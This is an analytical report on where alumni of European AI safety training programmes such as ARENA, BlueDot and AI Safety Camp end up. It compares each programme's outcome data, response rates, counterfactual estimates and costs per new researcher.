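# Where alumni of European AI safety training programmes end up

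## The programmes and how their alumni are tracked

AI safety is technical and policy work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Charities, student societies and small research organisations provide much of the training for it, in short programmes outside degree courses. In Europe, these range from weekly discussion groups to paid think tank posts lasting several months. Here, a programme counts as European if its organisers run it from Europe or hold it there, including in the UK, whatever the participants' nationality.

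Funders and applicants want to know what participants did after the programmes, and several programmes publish figures on this. The figures are hard to compare because programmes take people at different career stages and track them afterwards in different ways.

### From reading group to paid post

Student groups ask the least of newcomers. In early 2025 OAISI, the AI safety society at Oxford, ran an introductory course that took two hours a week for six weeks, in groups of five to eight, with no reading outside the sessions. The first three weeks covered the general case for worrying about advanced AI, and the last three covered either technical work or governance. OAISI called this discussion course a fellowship, a word that elsewhere in the field usually means a selective programme of several months with a mentored project or a job placement. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs a six-week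 "Fast-Track" course and a mentoring scheme, MARS, which pairs students and early-career researchers with people from AI companies, think tanks and universities. The expected next step is more training or a first research project.

Online courses reach people who have no such group nearby. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and participants discuss the reading by video in groups of about eight. BlueDot describes its courses as the main entry point to the field and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. It points alumni to fellowships such as MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, and to jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

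Bootcamps are full-time and last one to five weeks. ML4Good (2026) houses about 20 people together for eight days, on either a technical track or a governance and strategy track, and teaching, food and lodging are free. It expects applicants to have taken a first step already, such as a BlueDot course or events with a university group, and aims for participants to move on to a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project. ARENA, in London, teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research over five weeks. Its applicants take a coding test and an interview, and ARENA says the programme is not entry-level.

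AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which teams spend three months, from January to April in the 2026 edition, on a research project their leader proposed. Leaders need some research experience and must commit at least ten hours a week; team members can be newcomers. AI Safety Camp calls itself part incubator and part talent funnel, so the intended next step depends on the participant. An experienced researcher might turn the team into an organisation, while a newcomer might find a job or learn that the work does not suit them.

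Research fellowships are the programmes closest to employment. At LASR Labs, participants work full-time in London for 13 weeks, in teams of three or four under an experienced supervisor, and each team must write an academic paper. LASR pays £15,000 towards living costs and recommends the programme to people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year.

Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements* describes a policy fellowship with an eight-week reading group, a one-week summit in Brussels and, for the fellows Talos rates highest, a six-month paid placement in a think tank, government or international organisation. Talos hopes that a permanent policy job will follow. *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, published by Centre for Future Generations, one of the hosts, says that placements last four to six months and that Talos funds them. This affects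 how fellows are counted, because a fellow on placement at a think tank works there but has not been hired with the think tank's own money.

### Why the outcomes should differ

LASR selects people who are nearly ready to be hired, while ML4Good selects people who have read a good deal about AI safety and now want to know what to do about it. Six months after an ML4Good bootcamp, a typical success is someone who has won a place on a fellowship, or who is still at university and has started a research project. A typical LASR success has a salaried job by then. If each programme reported the share of its alumni "working in AI safety", LASR would come out far ahead even if both did their jobs well, mostly because of whom each admitted.

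Participants' backgrounds can also vary widely within a single programme. LASR has taken both undergraduates and engineers with a decade at Google. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course, eight had come straight from AI safety work or another fellowship and eight were doctoral students. If someone already worked in the field before a course, the fact that they still work in it afterwards is weak evidence that the course had any effect.

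A programme's intensity also matters. A participant in AI Safety Camp's 2021/22 edition, commenting under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, considered the camp less influential than MATS and found this unsurprising because MATS is full-time and in person. They also thought the lighter commitment was useful because it lets people test whether they fit the field before giving up anything for it. A programme that exists partly for that test should expect some of its alumni to leave the field, and not all of those departures are failures. ARENA takes the same view of its own participants and considers it an equally useful result if they become less confident that the field suits them.

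The programmes share alumni because some participants go from one to another. BlueDot names ARENA and LASR among the places its students go next. *Apply for ARBOx4*, the announcement of a two-week bootcamp in Oxford, lists MATS and LASR among the destinations of past participants. Someone who takes the BlueDot course, then ARBOx, then LASR, and then finds a job can appear as a success in three sets of figures. Adding up the programmes' totals would therefore overstate how many people they have brought into the field.

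### Held in Europe, or for Europeans

ARENA and LASR Labs run in Europe but have an international intake. ARENA takes place in London, and its summer 2026 cohort came from the UK, the EU, the USA, Canada, India and Argentina. LASR Labs pays for flights and helps participants who need a visa. BlueDot's groups span time zones. AI Safety Camp meets remotely and mentions India as one of the places its newcomers come from.

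Other programmes recruit Europeans on purpose. Training for Good restricted its 2022 EU Tech Policy Fellowship to EU citizens, which excluded most British applicants (*Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*). ML4Good's bootcamps in France and the UK are for anyone based in or around Europe, regardless of citizenship.

Counting how many alumni "moved to London" or "left Europe" requires knowing where each person lived before the programme as well as after it. An ARENA participant from Buenos Aires who joins a company in San Francisco has moved to the Bay Area, but has not left Europe in the sense that concerns a European government worried about losing talent. A Londoner who stays in London should not be counted as having moved there. ARENA published only a list of the countries its participants came from, without saying how many came from each. Most programmes publish even less about origins,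 and name employers instead of cities when they describe outcomes.

### Two London institutions

Several of the programmes share an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which also houses safety organisations. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, dates its opening to September 2023 and describes its purpose as supporting individual researchers and small organisations. Early occupants included Apollo Research, ARENA, BlueDot and an extension phase of MATS. LISA became a registered charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's entry for *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, its legal name. LASR now works there alongside Apollo, ARENA and the Pivotal fellowship.

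LISA could increase the share of alumni recorded in London in two ways. Participants spend weeks beside people who work for possible employers in the city, which ought to make a London job easier to find. Every participant is also in London on the last day of a programme at LISA, even those about to fly home, so a location recorded then is weak evidence of where they will live.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body in London that studies the risks of advanced AI. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and some programmes still use that name. ML4Good, LASR, Talos and BlueDot all list it as an employer of their alumni. LASR's current and recent supervisors also include staff from three UK AISI research teams, which work on alignment, the science of evaluations and model transparency. UK AISI's staff do quite different jobs, so alumni who work there are not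 necessarily policy officials.

### Six destinations

Six destinations matter most for the question of where alumni go.

| Destination | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| London | Anyone who lives or works there, whatever the job |
| The Bay Area | Anyone who lives or works in San Francisco, Berkeley or the surrounding region |
| European academia | Doctoral students, postdocs and faculty at universities in Europe, including the UK |
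| European policy | People who make, advise on or study public rules for AI, at a government, EU institution, international body or think tank in Europe |
| A new organisation | People who founded or co-founded one after the programme |
| Work outside AI safety | People whose job has no aim of reducing severe harm from advanced AI |

Two of the six categories, London and the Bay Area, are places and the other four are kinds of work, so one person can belong to more than one. A doctoral student at a London university belongs under both London and European academia, and a founder in Berkeley belongs under both the Bay Area and a new organisation. The shares can therefore add up to more than 100%. They can also add up to less, because some people, such as a researcher at an independent safety institute in Paris, fit none of the six.

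The boundary of the last category is unclear. Frontier labs employ people who try to make their models safe and many more who work on selling them, and "works at OpenAI" could describe either. The programmes also define the field differently. ARENA chooses applicants partly on how likely they are to go into AI safety instead of general AI development, while AI Safety Camp accepts projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Someone who leaves research to campaign for a pause has stayed in the field by the camp's standard, but would count as having left under a definition limited to technical research.

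### How programmes find out

Organisers have three main ways of learning what alumni go on to do. The quickest is an exit survey, which participants fill in at the end of the programme. ARENA surveyed all 26 people who completed its summer 2026 course, once before it began and once on the last day. Nearly everyone responds to exit surveys because they are still on site. But most participants have not started their next job by then, so they can report only applications and intentions.

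An alumni survey goes out months or years after the programme, when people have had time to find work. By then organisers have lost touch with some of them, and others do not reply. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of the programmes' published claims, reports a 46% response rate for an alumni survey by MATS, which it counts among the more transparent programmes it examined. With more than half the answers missing, the results could look much better than they should if people with good news are more likely to reply.

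Profile tracking means looking alumni up on LinkedIn, in publication lists or on staff pages, and noting what they appear to be doing. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay manually reviewed more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that Clay believed could lead directly into a job. This method includes people who would have ignored a survey, provided they have an up-to-date public profile. It usually yields an employer and a job title, but it cannot show whether the person wanted that job or whether the fellowship helped them get it.

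Recruitment pages often show no sign of relying on any of these. ML4Good's announcements and BlueDot's course page list organisations where alumni work without giving the number at each, so an organisation could be listed because of a single alumnus.

The denominator of a percentage is the group it is calculated from, which may be everyone who started a programme, those who finished, or those who answered a survey. The choice can change the result greatly. If a programme admits 40 people, of whom 30 finish and 15 later answer a survey, and 12 of those 15 work in AI safety, it could report 80% of respondents, 40% of those who finished, or 30% of those it admitted. All three figures are accurate, but the last two implicitly count everyone who did not answer as not working in AI safety.

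None of the three methods can observe the counterfactual, meaning what a participant would have done without the programme, although surveys can ask people to guess. MATS did ask, but according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* it pooled the "possibly" and "probably" answers and had no comparison group. Clay has publicly invited others to work out what proportion of fellows would have entered the field anyway, but the audit found no sign that anyone had. Sometimes the dates settle a case without a study. Six of ARENA's 26 participants finished the summer 2026 course with a confirmed job in AI safety, but all six had the offer before the course began.

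## Whole cohorts traced by AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact

Two organisations have used profile tracking to follow whole cohorts, and both published results in 2024. AI Safety Camp had an outside firm look up people from three of its camps. BlueDot looked up everyone it had admitted to its 2022 course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. These results are now old, but the newer figures from both organisations are lists of known successes and headline rates, without a cohort that an outsider could check.

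### Tracing 101 people from three camps

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an assessment of the programme from Arb Research, a research consultancy, which published it in January 2024. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, assumed that the camp did nothing for researchers who were already established. They expected its main effect to be bringing in people who would otherwise never have joined the field, so they set out to estimate how many there were.

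Both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp Arb was assessing and had friends in its community. Arb disclosed this and said that Holton had investigated independently, though the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Arb also used Leech as its example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. He was then a doctoral student at the University of Bristol and had answered in the survey that the camp was pivotal for him.

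The camp had run eight editions when its organisers commissioned the work. Arb traced 101 participants from camps 4, 5 and 6, partly because those camps were long enough ago for participants to have published since. All three also ran online, so they did not differ in location.

Arb Research then checked each person's publication history for people who had published nothing before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Of the 101 people, 21 (20.8%) met this test. On the most optimistic reading, none of the 21 would have published on AI or AI safety without the camp.

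Arb did not accept that reading, and removed from the 21 anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. Such people might well have started publishing on AI without the camp. Arb judged that the remaining eight, or 7.9% of the 101, had plausibly changed career because of the camp. It described one of them, by then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, as representative of the group.

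Arb found that 67 of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, and that 48 had a publication on either subject. (Arb gives the 48 as 48.5%, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5%.) The 27 of those 48 who were not among the 21 had presumably published before the camp, or only through the camp project.

The test is rough. It counted any publication on AI, whether or not it had anything to do with safety, so some of the 21 may be ordinary machine-learning researchers. It missed anyone who went into policy, engineering or running an organisation without publishing. By removing people with a research background, Arb also removed any experienced machine-learning researchers whom the camp had persuaded to switch to safety. The figure of eight could therefore be too high or too low. Commenters under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* had similar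 doubts about judging the camp by its papers. One pointed out that the organisers' list had only eight papers since the first camp in 2018, and doubted that the number of papers tracked how well the programme worked.

A different objection, from a reader of the assessment, was that the camps had varied too much in format, leadership and participants to be sensibly evaluated together. Arb replied that it had worried about this too. The earliest camps met in person, when AI safety was more obscure, so they probably attracted people who were already committed and who, for the most part, could get to the venue. Arb therefore put more trust in the tracking data from camps 4 to 6.

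The reply answers the objection for the 101 people, but Arb's survey pooled participants from every camp. The tracking also provides little evidence about what an in-person camp might achieve. One alumnus of an early camp wrote that its main benefit was encouragement to start doing research at all, and guessed that this worked far better face to face. The camp now runs online, so the virtual cohorts are the better guide to it.

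### The survey and the 5–10% estimate

Arb Research also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of about 249 people replied (roughly 10%). Seventeen of the respondents worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, but the count does not separate paid researchers from people working in their spare time. One respondent had left the field and another was still trying to enter it.

Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Later in the assessment, the first count is given as five, with no explanation. The group is so small that this difference of one person raises the share from 17% to 21%.

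Arb expected people with very good or very bad experiences to be the most likely to reply, so it treated the 17% as too high. For a lower bound, it assumed that the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply, which gives four out of 249, or 1.6%. It considered the 7.9% from the tracking the most reasonable figure and widened it to a range of 5% to 10%. Arb was 70% confident that, if the camp continued unchanged, this share of participants would become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so.

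For 101 people, that range covers about five to ten individuals, so judging two or three careers differently would move the central figure across much of it. Arb also acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing after attending may have been about to start anyway. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Holton had expected almost everyone to be on that path already, and was surprised by how many people appeared to owe their position to the camp.

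Other answers suggest smaller effects on more people. Of 20 respondents, 14 had listed their camp work on later applications, but only two of the 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. The median respondent had been in contact with five other participants since the camp.

### The cost of a new researcher

The camp's organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb Research assumed 100 participants a year, which at a conversion rate of 5–10% would produce five to ten new researchers. It then divided the budgets by those numbers to get a cost per new researcher.

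| Yearly budget | Ten new researchers (10%) | Five new researchers (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

Arb quotes only the two middle results, $12,000 and $30,000, in its summary, but later uses a cost of about $40,000 per new researcher when comparing other uses of the money. The full range of $6,000 to $60,000 shows the uncertainty more fairly.

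Stipends account for much of the gap between the two budgets. In a funding appeal from the same period, AI Safety Camp's larger budget included $185,000 for stipends. Its cheaper budget paid participants nothing, so the $6,000 figure leaves out the value of their months of unpaid work. Arb also used the same conversion rates for both budgets, although people who need a stipend might drop out of a camp that doesn't offer one.

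The calculation also applies a conversion rate from small camps to a much larger intake. The three camps Arb traced averaged about 34 people each. Camp 4 had 32 participants besides the team leaders, and camp 9 had 130. A larger camp might admit more people with only a passing interest, but it might also admit more newcomers, who are the people it could convert.

Arb compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants for AI safety work. The fund spent about $53,000 on average to retrain one person for a year, and about $80,000 to support a researcher for a year. The camp is cheaper than the retraining grant in three of the four cases above. Arb's assumption that every grant created a new researcher favoured the grants. But Arb also warned against reading too much into the comparison, because the camp takes people at an earlier stage and some will need a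 retraining grant afterwards.

### The camp's list of employers

Arb tracked 101 people but did not tabulate where they went to work. The assessment instead reproduces a list that the organisers had compiled for fundraising, which covers all the camps. AI Safety Camp published a longer version in 2025, which is sorted below by kind of position.

| Position | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 29 | Apollo Research (4), Conjecture (3), the Centre for the Governance of AI, Redwood Research, Timaeus and PauseAI (2 each), and 14 organisations with one each, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
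| Founders | at least 16 | Ten organisations, including Apollo Research, Arb Research and BlueDot |
| Internships | 7 | Future of Humanity Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI and Google DeepMind (2 each), Machine Intelligence Research Institute (1) |
| Scholarships | 4 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Contracts | 1 | Anthropic |

Most of these employers are small non-profits and start-ups that work almost exclusively on AI safety. Five of the 57 entries are at frontier labs, and two of those are internships. The organisers would not count all five as good outcomes, since they wrote beside the list that they considered positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and had serious concerns about other companies trying to build general AI.

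Each entry is a position, and one person may account for several, for instance an internship followed by a job. The earlier version, which Arb reproduced, listed 47 positions, 22 of them jobs. AI Safety Camp then counted 251 participants over eight editions, so the list would have covered just under a fifth of them even if each position had belonged to a different person.

The true number in the field was certainly higher, because the organisers counted only the positions they knew about. They said at the time that they had not done a comprehensive survey, and that many other alumni were doctoral students or independent researchers. They had also undercounted the alumni at Apollo until one of them corrected the figure in a comment. The organisers then checked LinkedIn and found six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders.

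An events listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, repeats a claim that alumni have founded 10 organisations and secured 43 jobs in AI safety. The 2025 list also has 10 organisations, but only 29 jobs. Adding its internships, scholarships and contract brings that to 41, close to the 43 claimed. Some of the 43 may therefore be internships, although new hires could also explain the difference.

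By 2025 AI Safety Camp counted $1.4 million in follow-on funding for projects that began at a camp, up from about $600,000 a year or so earlier. One policy project from camp 8 received $594,000 of this. Its team later set up AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards for AI. One of the lab's staff wrote in 2025 that without the camp he would have entered the field full-time at least a year later.

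In its appeal for the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp again cited research, jobs and new organisations, but did not say what share of participants these involved. Arb's data on 101 people therefore remains the best evidence on what a typical participant did next. The camp says it exists for people outside London and the Bay Area, but Arb recorded publications and did not report anyone's city, so its data doesn't show how many participants later moved to either place.

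### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot's study is larger and more direct. It compares how many people were working on AI safety before the course with how many were doing so about two years later. The course is slightly older than the organisation. People applied in January 2022, when the team was still in Cambridge, and BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* dates BlueDot's founding to that August. The team moved to London in 2023.

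The course received 450 applications. BlueDot Impact offered places to 342 people and based its figures on all 342. Their applications included a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their plans and their experience of AI safety. From these, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. Staff later checked each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

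BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of the cohort, but 123 out of 342 is 36%, a difference too small to matter. The larger problem is that the 342 are people who were offered a place, and some may not have attended. In 2022 BlueDot did not know who was doing the reading or coming to the sessions. Facilitators could report attendance on a form but mostly did not. BlueDot calls the 123 "graduates", though some of them may have dropped out in the second week. The share among people who finished the course could be well above 36%, but nobody can now calculate it. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for the first course of 2022, which matches neither the number of applications nor the number of offers.

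BlueDot Impact claimed credit for only some of the 105. In their applications, 20 of these people had shown no interest in an AI safety career, either because they planned to do something else or had no plans. After comparing those applications with what the 20 had since done and with their survey answers, BlueDot believed that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. Its conclusion gives the number as 20, but "most of the 20" means that the course brought in between 11 and 20 people, or 3–6% of those offered a place.

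The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. Based on the participants' survey answers, BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. That may be right, but the study gives no estimate of how much sooner they found roles and does not report how many people answered the survey.

The course cost about £440 per student, or around £150,000 in total. That is £7,500 for each of the 20 people, or nearly £14,000 each if the course made the difference for only 11 of them. Both figures are in the lower part of Arb's range for AI Safety Camp, before counting any benefit to the 85.

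Two features of the study probably make the course look more effective than it was. The study has no comparison group, although BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants it did not admit. If many of them were also working on AI safety by 2024, much of the increase would reflect the field's growth and applicants' motivation. BlueDot also does not report anyone leaving the field. It counts the 105 as new entrants, which is correct only if all 18 people who worked on AI safety in 2022 still did so two years later.

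### BlueDot's later placement claims

BlueDot says its courses have improved greatly since 2022. It now tracks attendance, disbands poorly attended groups, and pays facilitators to teach several groups each. It also thinks graduates have many more jobs to apply for. For these reasons, it expects its current courses to do more good than the one it studied. The newer numbers are not enough to confirm this, because BlueDot gives them without explaining its method.

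BlueDot Impact stated on its homepage in autumn 2026 that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not define an impactful role or say which graduates it counted, when it counted them or how it found out. The courses now include biosecurity, so some of the roles may be unrelated to AI. The figure might also include people who already worked in the field and changed employer.

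BlueDot's 25% figure probably describes a smaller group than all its alumni, or "impactful roles" includes much more than AI safety jobs. A quarter of its 10,000 or more alumni would be at least 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on the same homepage that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. It is hard to believe that its alumni make up so much of the field.

Two recruitment texts give rougher figures for BlueDot Impact. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot said it had trained over 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs", which comes to about 20%. According to a 2026 job-board profile, it had trained 7,000 people, and hundreds of graduates worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. If that is accurate, far more of BlueDot's alumni than of AI Safety Camp's work at frontier labs and in government, but "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900,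 and many of these people may have worked there before they took a course.

BlueDot Impact says it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and that most of its 20 staff work there or in London. The 2022 cohort clearly belongs to a European programme, but the 25% figure includes graduates from before and after the move. BlueDot gives no breakdown by country for either.

### How far the two studies agree

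| | AI Safety Camp, camps 4–6 | BlueDot, 2022 course |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 101 participants | 342 people offered a place |
| Active at follow-up | 48 (48%) had published on AI or AI safety | 123 (36%) worked on AI safety roughly full-time |
| Newly active since the programme | 21 (21%) | 105 (31%) |
| Credited to the programme | 8 (8%) | up to 20 (6%) |

In both cohorts, at least a third of the people were active in AI safety by the time of the follow-up, but each organisation credited its programme with well under a tenth. The first result is less surprising, because both programmes choose from people who sought out training in AI safety, and many of them will end up in the field whether or not they are accepted.

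The 8% and 6% figures are not directly comparable because the two organisations gave credit by different rules. Arb Research excluded people who already had research experience, while BlueDot Impact excluded people who already wanted a career in AI safety. Under BlueDot's rule, the camp would probably have received credit for fewer than eight people, since almost everyone who applies to it is interested in the subject. Under Arb's rule, BlueDot could have claimed many of its 85, who had tentative plans but were not yet contributing. The true effects might therefore differ a good deal despite the similar percentages, and nobody has applied one rule to both cohorts.

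Both rules also treat the effect as all or nothing. Someone who entered the field in 2023 but would otherwise have entered in 2025 adds nothing to either total, even though two extra years of work are worth something to an employer and more to anyone who thinks time is short. However, both organisations had a reason to prefer a generous answer, since one was assessing itself and the other was working for its client, and this makes their modest estimates more believable.

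Some people have been through both programmes. One commenter on Arb's assessment described leaving a job and spending four months on a camp project while also taking the reading course that BlueDot's courses grew out of. The commenter then did two rounds of MATS and a year of independent research.

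## What ARENA's participants report on the last day

ARENA, the machine-learning bootcamp at LISA in London, asks participants about their careers on the last day of the course, whereas nobody traced participants in AI Safety Camp and BlueDot until years later. ARENA has reported on most of its cohorts since 2023, so its figures can be compared across cohorts. They also show how much a placement rate can depend on job offers participants already had when they arrived.

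### Two surveys, five weeks apart

ARENA surveys participants before the course and on the last day, mostly asking for ratings out of ten, such as their level in a technical skill or how sure they are that AI safety is the right field for them. Staff sort the answers to open questions by theme. The results cover everyone who completes the course, but not people who drop out. ARENA 8.0, the summer 2026 course, started with 27 participants and reported on the 26 who finished.

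Asking the same questions twice works fairly well for skills. In ARENA 8.0, the average self-rating for testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3. But beginners may not know enough to rate themselves accurately. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said they had only later realised how much they did not know, so their first ratings were too high and hid part of their progress. ARENA has since asked participants to judge their first ratings in hindsight. In ARENA 7.0, about as many said they had overestimated themselves as underestimated themselves. In ARENA 8.0, most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate their improvement.

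ARENA publishes no such before-and-after comparison for jobs. Its reports list participants' occupations on arrival and their career status at the end, but the categories differ, so readers cannot calculate the change. Neither list includes the number of participants who already had an AI safety post lined up on the first day. When ARENA mentions earlier offers, it does so in a remark alongside the figures.

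### Six cohorts compared

The table leaves out the first cohort, which had five full-time participants, and the third, which had 11. An empty cell means the report gives no figure.

| Cohort | Applications | Completed | Confirmed AI safety post | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply | Not pursuing the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, May–June 2023 | | | 1 | 1 | | |
| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 4 | | 24 | |
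| 5.0, April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 8 | | 19 | |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 | |
| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 29 | | 4 | 24 | |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 1 |

The first row is not really comparable with the others. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, lists the next steps participants mentioned, such as returning to university, applying to labs or seeking a grant for independent research, but does not count them. Sixteen people answered most of the exit survey's career questions. The row's two figures are successes the organisers knew of when they wrote the report. One participant had joined an evaluations team at OpenAI, and another had reached the final rounds for an engineering job at Google DeepMind.

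In the ARENA 6.0 row the categories overlap, since one of the four people with a confirmed offer was also applying or planning to apply elsewhere. The ARENA 7.0 row omits one person, who worked part-time on alignment and did not want to go full-time. Elsewhere in the same report, ARENA gives 25 people as applying or planning to apply, apparently by including this person. Either way, all 29 people are accounted for without a confirmed post, so probably nobody had one.

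From ARENA 4.0 onwards, 103 of 143 people (72%) said they were applying or planned to apply, by far the most common answer. It is also the least informative, because ARENA selects applicants partly for their likelihood of going into AI safety. Finding that most still intend to do so five weeks later mainly confirms that the selection worked.

### Offers that came before the course

ARENA 8.0 has the most complete figures. Of the 26 people who finished, six had a confirmed full-time post starting within four months and six more were in a hiring process. Eight were applying for jobs and five planned to apply later. The last person was going into work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. ARENA counts this person as not pursuing AI safety, though a broader definition of the field might include them.

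Six of the 26 people (23%) had a post on the last day. Counting those in hiring processes raises the rate to 46%, and adding everyone who was applying or planning to apply raises it to 96%. None of these rates measures the course's effect on job prospects, because all six posts had been agreed before it began. Of the 20 people who arrived without a post, none had one on the last day.

Five weeks is very little time to find an opening, interview and receive an offer, so that result is less damning than it sounds. The participants who already had offers also had a sensible reason to attend. ARENA explained after the 5.0 course that people in this position mostly wanted to learn material that would help them do their new jobs better. Their employers may have benefited, but the course had not brought these participants into the field.

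Being accepted might conceivably have helped some of the six before they attended. ARENA told applicants whether they had been accepted on 15 April 2026, nearly six weeks before the first day, so a successful applicant could have mentioned it in a job interview. The report does not date the job offers precisely enough to tell.

Two of the six hiring processes in ARENA 8.0 came about because the participants were at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these "counterfactual placements", which is an overstatement because a hiring process can end in rejection. If both participants were hired, the course would have helped place two of the 20 who arrived without a job. In ARENA 6.0, at least two participants traced a hiring process to the programme, and another had found a part-time role through it. ARENA 7.0 had one such hiring process. The three cohorts together had at least five among 82 people, and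 ARENA has not reported how any of them ended.

ARENA 5.0 has the highest placement rate in the table, with eight posts among 28 people (29%). Most of the eight already had their offers when they arrived. ARENA also counted people who would continue with work they were already doing, and some of the posts were doctoral places. A doctoral student in AI safety who took the five-week course and then returned to the same university could therefore count as having a confirmed position.

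The placement rate seems to depend heavily on whom ARENA admits, so the easiest way to raise it would be to admit more people who already have jobs. Eight alignment researchers joined ARENA 5.0, and eight people left it with jobs. Eight people came to ARENA 8.0 from AI safety work or fellowships, and six left with jobs. ARENA 7.0 took only three AI safety researchers and apparently had no confirmed jobs, yet its participants gave it the highest enjoyment score of any cohort, 9.7 out of 10, and ARENA considered it arguably the most successful course of that grant period. ARENA 6.0 fits the pattern less well, with one alignment researcher and four jobs.

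Over the five cohorts from 4.0 to 8.0, 22 of 143 people (15%) finished with a confirmed post. At least 11 of the 22 had their offer before the course, including all six in 8.0 and more than half of the eight in 5.0. So at most 11 people (8%) secured a post during the course. The number is probably lower, because ARENA does not say when the offers in 4.0 and 6.0 were made.

### Turning away from the field

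At the end of ARENA 4.0, four of the 33 participants had full-time AI safety posts and 24 were applying or planning to apply. The share with posts was 12%, about half that of ARENA 8.0, but the difference is not evidence that the course has improved. A commenter on the report was impressed that four people had completed entire hiring processes in about a month, and asked how ARENA had managed it. The later cohorts suggest that some or all of the four already had their offers.

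Two participants had become less certain that AI safety was right for them. ARENA already saw such doubts as a useful result in 2024, and described the course as a way to test a career change with comparatively little commitment. It expected a few people to lose confidence, and thought this would confirm that the material was hard enough to be a real test.

One reader doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to test fit compared with a hackathon. An ARENA organiser replied that the cost per person was fairly low because the programme pays no stipends, and that many capable people are unsuited to this kind of engineering for good reasons. The organiser considered two out of 33 a low rate of attrition. Another commenter put the grant for this cohort at £245,895, or about £7,450 per participant. That is a lot for a test of fit alone, but the money also pays for training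 everyone who stays.

The organisers' argument is sound in part, because an engineer who discovers in a month that the work does not suit them has lost much less than one who discovers it a year after resigning. However, a drop in certainty is weaker than a decision to leave, and someone who went from nine out of ten to eight would count as less certain. Five of the 33 had neither a post nor plans to apply, and the report does not explain what they intended to do.

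ARENA's test also rarely gives a negative result. Participants' average confidence that the field was right for them rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points in every cohort from 4.0 to 8.0. Some of this rise is to be expected among people chosen for their commitment. The timing may also contribute, since participants answer at the end of an enjoyable month with people who share their interests, and before months of failed applications could give them doubts.

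### After the last day

An alumnus of ARENA 2.0 described this problem in a comment on the report. They wanted to work on alignment and were applying to several labs, but had gone without full funding for several months. They thought there was a good chance they would spend the following year on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful instead of safer. An exit survey on the last day of the course would have recorded this person as applying for AI safety roles.

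In an exchange about whether ARENA was training future capabilities researchers, its founder, Callum McDougall, said the median participant in ARENA 2.0 put their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety at over 70%. He also described what the five full-time participants in the first cohort had gone on to do, about a year after their course. This included internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, interpretability work at the research group EleutherAI, places at MATS and funded independent research. McDougall was pleased with what all five had done, but some of these activities were temporary, and he did not say what each person was doing when he made the comment.

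This seems to be the only published account of a whole ARENA cohort at a later date. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to ask the 2.0 participants after about six months whether the course had helped them get their current jobs, but they do not appear to have published any results. McDougall also said he would change his mind about the risk if a check a year later found more than a trivial fraction of alumni working on capabilities. The more recent reports do not follow up on earlier cohorts. Thirteen people were applying for jobs when ARENA 5.0 ended, and the 6.0 report does not include how many of them found one. ARENA described the technical AI safety job market as highly competitive after the 7.0 course, so most of them may not have found one.

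ARENA has looked into what happens to some of the people it turns down, which is harder than following up alumni and potentially more useful. A member of its staff mentioned this work in the discussion of a proposal by a former participant who had also taught on the course. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argued that ARENA's main value to the field was as a signal, because it picks out people who would do well at the next programme anyway. The staff member replied that, in an unpublished analysis, attendance did make a difference for applicants close to the admission threshold.

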